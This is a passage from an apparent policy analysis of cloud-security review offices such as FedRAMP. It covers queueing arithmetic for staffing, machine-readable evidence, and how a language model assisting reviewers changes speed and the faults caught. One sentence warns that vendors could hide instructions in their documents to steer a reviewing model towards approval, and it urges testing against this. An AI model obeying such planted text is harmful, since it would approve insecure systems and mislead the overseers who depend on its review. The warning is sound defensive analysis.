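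Suppose a central AI office receives 9.5 new cases a month and has ten reviewers, each of whom can decide one case a month. The reviewers are busy 95% of the time. The formula for a shared queue, described earlier, gives the average wait before a review begins.

| Reviewers | Average wait before review | Cases waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 days | 16 |
| 11 | 11 days | 3 or 4 |
| 12 | 4 days | 1 |

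Adding an eleventh reviewer increases the staff by 10% and cuts the wait by more than three-quarters. Over a year, that would save the office's 114 applicants about 147 months of waiting in total. If the reviewer costs $250,000, each month saved costs about $1,700. A twelfth reviewer would save only about 26 more months, at nearly $10,000 each, so a government might prefer to spend the money on better tests.

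Losing a reviewer has the opposite effect. Nine reviewers could not keep up with 9.5 cases a month, so the backlog would grow by six cases a year until the office found a replacement. FedRAMP's difficulty in keeping staff therefore matters as much as its difficulty in hiring them.

These are long-run averages for fully trained reviewers. A recruit who needs six months of help from a colleague will slow the office down at first. An extra reviewer deciding 12 cases a year would also need seven and a half years to clear a backlog of 90, the number FedRAMP had waiting. To clear it sooner, governments need temporary extra staff or a change in the review.

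### Programs and AI models as reviewers

Automation can raise throughput without hiring more reviewers. The more established kind is machine-readable evidence, which helped shorten reviews in the second 20x pilot. In July 2026 FedRAMP released a browser tool that lets vendors check the format of their files before they apply, so reviewers don't have to spend time on the mistakes vendors find.

A program will check only what its designers thought to measure, and reviewers still have to decide whether the evidence is convincing. FedRAMP limited the first group in the second pilot to three participants and granted their authorizations on 6 March 2026, 108 days after the pilot opened, although the vendors spent some of that time preparing.

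Newer automation uses a language model to read the vendor's documents, summarise them and point out possible faults. No government appears to have published a trial of this from 2025 or 2026 that measured both the time saved and the faults missed. Both measurements are needed because the result depends on how reviewers use the model.

Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 80% of serious faults, a model catches 85%, and their misses are independent. If the reviewer reads the whole file and then checks the model's list, together they catch 97% of the faults (1 − 0.2 × 0.15), but the office saves no time. If the reviewer looks only at what the model flags, the review is quicker but catches 68% (0.85 × 0.8), fewer than the reviewer would catch alone.

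The second method is tempting because even a small saving in time per case shortens a long queue. In the earlier example of one reviewer who can decide 50 cases a year and receives 45, a tool that cut the time per case by 20% would reduce the average time to a decision from 73 days to 21. An office that reported only the shorter wait would look successful even if its reviews had become weaker.

The 97% is also optimistic, because people and models may miss the same faults. Neither can find a problem in a diagram that the vendor never supplied, as FedRAMP's reviewers found with Microsoft's GCC High. The vendor also writes the documents that the model reads, so it could hide instructions in them to steer the model towards approval. An office should test its reviewing model against such attacks before relying on it.

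A good trial would use old files whose faults experts already know. The office would randomly assign each file to a reviewer with the model or one without it, then record the hours spent and the faults found. To reliably detect a fall from 80% to 68% in the share of faults found, the trial would need about 200 known faults in each group, and more to detect a smaller fall. That is a large collection for one office, but FedRAMP, the departments and the inspectors general could assemble it together.

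### Which options pass the three tests

A review office scales if it keeps up with its cases, decides before the version under review is out of date, and still catches serious faults. Each way of speeding up review helps with some of these goals and may harm others.

| Option | Keeping up with cases | Deciding in time | Catching serious faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| More reviewers | Helps in proportion to the number hired | Helps greatly when the office is nearly full | Little known risk, if recruits are well trained |
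| Fees from vendors | Pay for more reviewers as demand grows | Same as more reviewers | Risk if the office can't spend fees on monitoring |
| Deadlines with a penalty | Add no capacity | Help | Possible harm to cases decided just before the deadline |
| Narrower review | Helps at once | Helps at once | Loses any fault that only the dropped checks would find |
| Machine-readable evidence | Helps with routine checks | Helps, and allows checks after each update | Helps with security settings, not with accuracy |
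| AI models that assist reviewers | May help a great deal | May help a great deal | Could improve or weaken the review |

A government that imposes a strict deadline before it adds capacity will get a narrower review, even if it never decides to lower the standard. If an office can decide 50 cases a year but receives 55, its reviewers can keep the average time to a decision at 73 days only by raising their pace to 60 cases a year. They must then spend about 17% less time on each case, so they ask fewer questions.

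A government that wants a narrower review should decide which checks to drop, then run the full review on a sample of the systems approved without them. If the full review finds nothing important that the narrower one missed, the dropped checks were unnecessary. For the benefits assistant, the office could probably drop a second reading of the vendor's security file, but not the test on closed claims.
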